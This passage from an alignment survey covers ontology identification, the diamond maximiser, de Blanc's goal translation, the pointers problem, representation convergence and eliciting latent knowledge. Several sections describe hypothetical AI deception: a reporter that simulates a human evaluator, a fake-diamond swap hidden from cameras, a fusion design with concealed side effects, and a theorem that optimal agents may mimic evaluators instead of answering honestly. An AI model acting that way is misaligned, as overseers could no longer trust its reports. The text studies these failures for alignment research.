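In all of these experiments, the reward was already exact, because a program in the simulator checked without error whether the agent had reached the coin, the cheese or the right sphere. A learning agent receives only numbers from the reward function, so two reward functions that give the same numbers at every step of training produce the same agent, all else being equal, even if one was written more carefully.

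| Experiment | What a more exact reward would have changed | What improves the behaviour, or might |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level | Nothing | Random coin positions in some training levels |
| Cheese in the corner | Nothing | Cheese in a much larger part of the maze |
| Yellow line | Nothing in training, but it would settle whether choosing the gem is an error | Training mazes that separate colour from shape |
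| Keys and chests | Nothing | Training mazes with more keys than chests |
| Spheres and a guide | Nothing | Training with a wider range of guides |
| Brown and Young's objects | Nothing | A different training history |

Exact features don't guarantee the right goal either, as a toy example from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user called Alice. A designer has written the features, which are the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and the assistant learns only their weights. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also explain her choices, although they treat expensive night flights as desirable. This is one of the choices Alice made:

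| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, no stops, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Alice's strong dislike of stops explains her choice under either set of weights. When the assistant later chooses from a new list, the learned weights make it book the flight she would like least. A past choice between two flights that differed only in price would show that Alice prefers to pay less, whereas a more precise definition of "night" wouldn't help.

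## The argument that the correspondence must be formalised

A more exact reward would have changed little in those experiments, but some researchers argue that much more capable agents need a formal account of how the goal's terms map onto the agent's model of the world. The argument concerns agents that can change their own ontology, meaning the kinds of things and properties they use to describe the world. Such an agent might come to describe a cup in terms its designer never used.

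### An agent that makes diamonds

The standard example is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) uses it because diamond seems easy to define. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

To set aside limits on computing power, suppose we base the agent on AIXI, an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI works as follows:

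1. It treats every computer program that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards as a hypothesis about its environment. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.
2. After each observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else.
3. It uses the remaining programs to calculate the expected reward of every possible sequence of actions up to some fixed length.
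4. It takes the first action of the best sequence and starts again.

To make AIXI pursue diamonds, we would have to replace the reward in the calculation with the amount of diamond in each program's version of the world. We know what a program's outputs mean, because they must match the data from the agent's camera, but its inner workings can take any form. One program might store a list of atoms, while another might simulate a universe whose inhabitants work out what the camera will show next. Nobody knows a general rule for finding "diamond" inside all such programs. Finding the goal's terms in an agent's model is called ontology identification.

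The designer could instead allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. Suppose each atom in these models has a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function can then count the type-6 atoms that have exactly four type-6 atoms on their lists. A chemist checking this rule would notice that it also counts the central atom of neopentane, a gas. This flaw is minor because only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, so the agent would still get more utility from its carbon by making diamond.

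A worse problem arises when the agent's experiments reveal nuclear physics. If the agent can still consider only worlds made of classical atoms, its best hypothesis may be that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside this imaginary computer, and its behaviour would be hard to predict. If the agent can replace its model, the new one contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing of type 6, so the utility function returns 0 for every state and all actions seem equally good.

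A chemist would redefine a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus. This also settles whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, a question that couldn't be expressed in the old model. It does count, because it has six protons, even though it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument for formalising the mapping has four premises:

1. The goal is about the world and not about the agent's inputs.
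2. The designer can't fix the agent's model of the world in advance.
3. No general rule finds the goal's terms in an arbitrary model.
4. Training leaves the mapping open outside the training cases.

It concludes that a reliable agent needs a formal account of how the goal's terms map onto its model.

The kitchen robot that covers its lens shows why inputs aren't enough. Soares makes the same point with a real case from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillating circuit, but the search found a circuit that worked as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

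The model may change because the designer's physics is wrong. Soares points out that scientists once thought the world was Newtonian, and that an agent meant to go beyond its programmers' knowledge can't assume their physics is correct. The model may also change for more ordinary reasons, such as retraining. If developers retrain a kitchen robot's network, the unit that used to track cups may track something else, and any rule that relies on that unit will stop working.

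The premise about arbitrary models describes an open problem. Nobody has found a general rule, but that doesn't prove there is none. The claim about training has better support, from the experiments with coins and gems and from a theorem discussed below.

The four premises, if true, show only that nothing yet guarantees the right mapping. To conclude that the correspondence must be formalised, Soares adds that testing alone can't make smarter-than-human systems highly reliable, and that justified confidence requires a theoretical understanding of the problem such a system has to solve. That understanding would include a measure that scores agents by what happens in their environment, and such a measure requires a way to evaluate a model of the environment in terms of the goal.

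The agent wouldn't have to run this measure itself. No computer can run AIXI either, but its definition led to computable approximations with interesting results. So Soares's demand is closer to the proved correspondences of situated automata than to a rule that a robot stores and runs to recognise cups.

### Avoiding the problem

A designer could define the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, notes that the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent learns, so such a goal never needs translating. De Blanc rejects this option because the people who build an agent care about how it affects its environment.

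Another option is to keep the model fixed or supervise every change to it. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, explains that the problem was not yet a practical one because programmers could still design the categories or test a system as it learned. This approach works well for a kitchen robot whose network stays the same after training, but less well for a system that learns independently, especially if it learns things its programmers don't understand.

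A designer who lets the model change can still restrict its form. For example, the agent might consider only causal networks, in which arrows show which variables influence which. The designer could then define diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. That definition would be meaningless if the model could be any program.

But a picture has many causes, including the camera, the lighting and perhaps a photograph of a diamond. The world may also not fit the permitted form naturally, and then the best hypothesis could be a network that simulates something else, as the atomic agent's giant computer does. Narrowing the form makes the goal's terms easier to find but also makes the form more likely to exclude the real world.

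### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc gives a procedure for carrying a goal over from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability that action x leads from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models use the same actions and sensor readings.

The procedure looks for two translations. The first, φ, turns a state of the new model into probabilities for states of the old one. The other, φ⁻¹, goes in the opposite direction, though it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of translations lets each model stand in for the other:

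- T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ. We can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back.
- T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹. The same works in the other direction.
- A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹. Translating a state leaves the predicted sensor readings about the same.

A program measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It then adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ step by step to reduce the total. The utility of a new state s is the average utility of the old states it translates to:

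U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U(o).

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program.

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | New utility |
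|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect, without anyone having to redefine its goal by hand.

The two models still don't match exactly. Moving right from the new square 3 always leads to the new square 4, but predicting the same move through the old model gives the new square 4 a probability of only about 0.36. Half the time, the new square 3 translates to the old square 3, which leads to the right-hand end. The other half of the time, it translates to the old square 2, which leads to the old square 3, and this translates back to the new square 4 with a probability of 0.72.

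If the agent's goal had been the old square 2, the new square 2 would have a utility of 1 and the new square 3 a utility of about 0.5. Whether the middle square should count for half depends on what the agent's owner wants, and neither model contains that information.

A finer model can also include distinctions that the old goal doesn't cover. Suppose an agent values ten positions by their numbers, 0 to 9, and then discovers that each consists of ten smaller positions, numbered 0 to 99 overall. If every small position translates to the larger one around it, position 99 is worth no more than position 90, so the agent has no reason to continue from 90 to 99, even though its owner might well have wanted it to.

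De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also relies only on the models' structure. Suppose the old model records which of two identical cups is the guest's, and swapping the cups would change none of its predictions. A translation that swaps them would score as well as the correct one, so a goal about the guest's cup could become a goal about the other cup. Umili and colleagues' undetectable renamings have the same cause.

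### When the goal belongs to someone else's model

De Blanc's agent translates its own goal, but an agent that works for a person needs to pursue goals stated in terms of that person's model. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that people mostly value latent variables, which they infer using a model but don't observe. For instance, someone may want a friend who went missing years ago to be happy, even though they will never find out whether the friend is.

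In one of Wentworth's examples, a customer pays to have their name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, the customer may never know, but they didn't get what they wanted. In another example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, and the AI may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

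The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. An AI that adopts the person's model may make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts is an extreme case.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, doubts there is a general way to find such correspondences. Demski would rather the AI learn how people would, on reflection, want it to handle these cases, since people have experience discovering that something they valued isn't real. Wentworth thinks a general method is probably possible, provided it can report an error when nothing corresponds.

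A reviewer of the essay outlines a set-up in which the agent doesn't have to translate its goal after a discovery. The designer writes a deliberately incomplete model that leaves many probabilities open, and defines the reward on the model's states. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map from its states to those of the incomplete model, and this map must be consistent with how the states change. The reward is therefore defined under every hypothesis from the start.

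For the kitchen robot, the incomplete model might have only two states, "cup in the sink" and "cup elsewhere". A designer could write this without knowing what the robot will learn about cups. But the model would constrain the maps very little, so a map that treats any white object in the sink as the cup might also be acceptable. A more detailed model would rule out more of the wrong maps, but it would also be more likely to conflict with what the robot discovers.

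### Whether capable models converge

Wentworth's optimism depends partly on natural abstractions, categories that any capable learner would find useful for prediction. Examining one tree, for example, gives information about others, so even an alien or an AI with a very different model should notice the pattern. If most things people care about are natural abstractions, capable agents won't have arbitrary models, and the lack of a rule for arbitrary models matters less.

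The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a similar prediction about neural networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the idea that, as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge towards a single representation that reflects the statistical structure of the world. They should converge even if the models have different designs or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text.

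One way to test this is to compare nearest neighbours. For each of N inputs, such as images, researchers list the k other inputs that network A represents most similarly, and do the same for network B. The score is the average proportion that the two lists share:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ |neighbours of i in A ∩ neighbours of i in B| / k.

If each list has ten images and the lists share four on average, the score is 0.4. Random lists drawn from 1,000 images would score about 0.01.

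Work from 2026 supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls Aristotelian. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, a model's size can inflate similarity scores, so Gröger and colleagues corrected for the scores that randomly matched data would produce. After this correction, larger models still agreed more about which inputs were neighbours, but not about the distances between them, and most of the trend towards a shared overall geometry disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that such results can differ because the measures test for different kinds of similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations converge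 towards.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested networks that predict how an agent's actions will change its surroundings. They trained predictors of the same design in five simulated environments, but gave them images processed by different pretrained networks. In most environments, the predictors that used the transformers DINOv2, SigLIP or MAE increasingly placed the same inputs close together as training went on. The predictor that used ResNet, an older convolutional design, did not clearly converge with the others.

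The researchers then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained adapters to convert the activations. The table shows how often planning with the combined predictor succeeded in two navigation tasks.

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
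| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The failures in the last two rows probably occurred because the MAE predictor plans less well in Wall even on its own. The other results are good evidence that different networks can learn compatible information about what actions do. But the adapters had to learn to convert one network's activations into the other's. The planner also received its goal as a picture processed by the same pretrained network, so nobody had to find a feature such as "at the target" inside a predictor.

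Two networks can also represent the same inputs as neighbours and make the same mistake. If both represent white bowls as very similar to white cups, they may score highly on this test and both put the bowl in the sink. Convergence makes it more likely that a capable network has some feature for cups, but a designer still has to find that feature and check that it excludes bowls.

### Easier and harder changes

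A single general rule may not be necessary. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems, some much easier than others:

| Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules. |
| Multiple realisability | Pain may involve different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee. |
| Incommensurability | Two theories' concepts don't line up with each other. |
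| Environmental context | The circumstances of a goal change enough that the agent should reconsider how to pursue it. |
| Social context | A pointing finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. |
| Warrantless goal | Someone asks an agent to find their sister, but they have no sister. |
| Perverse instantiation | An agent told to make people happy puts them all on a dopamine drip. |

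Simple reductions are easier because bridge laws connect a term in one theory to a term in another. A bridge law for carbon would be "an atom is carbon if and only if its nucleus has six protons". With this law, the diamond maximiser could rewrite its utility function and keep pursuing its goal. Discoveries often supply such laws, because scientists learn what carbon atoms are made of by studying carbon. The diamond maximiser, the field's standard example, may therefore be one of the easier cases.

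Dividing the problem up gives designers somewhere to start, but they can't know in advance which kind of change an agent will face. Pärnpuu accepts that this unpredictability is part of the problem. The agent would have to recognise the kind of problem for itself. If it mistook the request to find a sister for a translation problem, for example, it might settle for the closest match and bring back a cousin.

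### Learning to report what a model knows

One commenter on Wentworth's essay argues that a highly capable AI will probably understand very well what people mean by their words, which might suggest that it already has the mapping. Wentworth replies that this understanding isn't enough. He imagines an AI that is trained with a reward whenever a person pushes a button. The person promises to push it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pushing the button.

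In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report the information it has. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake. A network that predicts the video accurately presumably has information about the swap, even if the video doesn't show it.

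The researchers consider adding a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. It can succeed either as a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms, or as a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

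| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is safe and in plain view | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: a thief obviously takes the diamond | "No" | "No" |
| Later: a thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect fake | "No" | "Yes" |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model and a human's. Sometimes the map is short. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, a simple program can search the points inside the vault for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy models whose parts don't match any concept a person would recognise.

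Because both kinds of reporter answer the training questions correctly, the report looks for penalties that would favour the direct translator. It also finds a way for each of them to fail:

- Penalise complexity. The human simulator has to include a person's whole model of the world, which sounds more complex than a translation. But if the predictor is large enough, translating its contents could be even more complex.
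- Penalise computing time. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. But if the training questions are easy, simulating a person may also take little time. The report leaves open whether harder questions would make this penalty work.
- Penalise reliance on the predictor's last steps. The human simulator depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, so a bad reporter can answer "yes" without waiting for the video.

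Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so these counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, not that it usually would.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general result. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation. If a training method does not favour any particular agent among those that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. In one of their examples, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent could be learning to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion. These predictions would differ only when the code had bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

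The result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern. Suppose 5% of the examples contain a kind of bug that the engineer always misses. An agent that gives the true answer is marked right 95% of the time, while one that predicts the engineer's answer is marked right every time. Friedl and colleagues prove that every optimal agent must simulate the evaluator under these conditions.

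The theorem is good support for the premise that training leaves the mapping open, but its scope is limited. When the evaluator makes no training errors, it shows that a dishonest agent is possible, not that one is likely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, as the CoinRun experiments showed. The theorem also covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so a method that uses the agent's internal activations might avoid the problem. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be when nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question.

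*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it each time how good the evaluator is. After training, the model has to answer as if its evaluator were ideal. The proposal draws on evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, without telling networks which statements were true, researchers have found patterns in their activations that track whether a statement is true. But the model still has to generalise from evaluators that exist to one that doesn't, and nothing guarantees that it will do so correctly.

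### Definitions that need grounding

A different objection is that formalising a goal doesn't connect it to the world. If someone defines diamond in terms of nuclei, protons and electric charge, each of those terms needs its own connection to what the agent's instruments detect. More definitions would only add more terms to connect, as in Harnad's example of learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Brooks's robots avoided this difficulty because they stored no model whose terms needed connecting.

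This is a strong objection to relying on a definition alone, but a formal account of the mapping doesn't have to define diamond. De Blanc's procedure, for example, doesn't define a corridor. It connects the old model to the new one through the sensor readings and actions they share, which belong to the same physical machine. If the owner replaces the robot's camera, the procedure no longer applies as it stands, and de Blanc leaves that case to future work.

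The procedure also passes on only a connection that already exists. The agent's original goal is about the end of a real corridor because a programmer understood the four-square model and the sensors could detect the real end. If the sensors had registered a poster of a wall as the end of the corridor, the new model could have the same error, however well the translation worked. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's proofs likewise depended on a designer who could state what each sensor reading meant.
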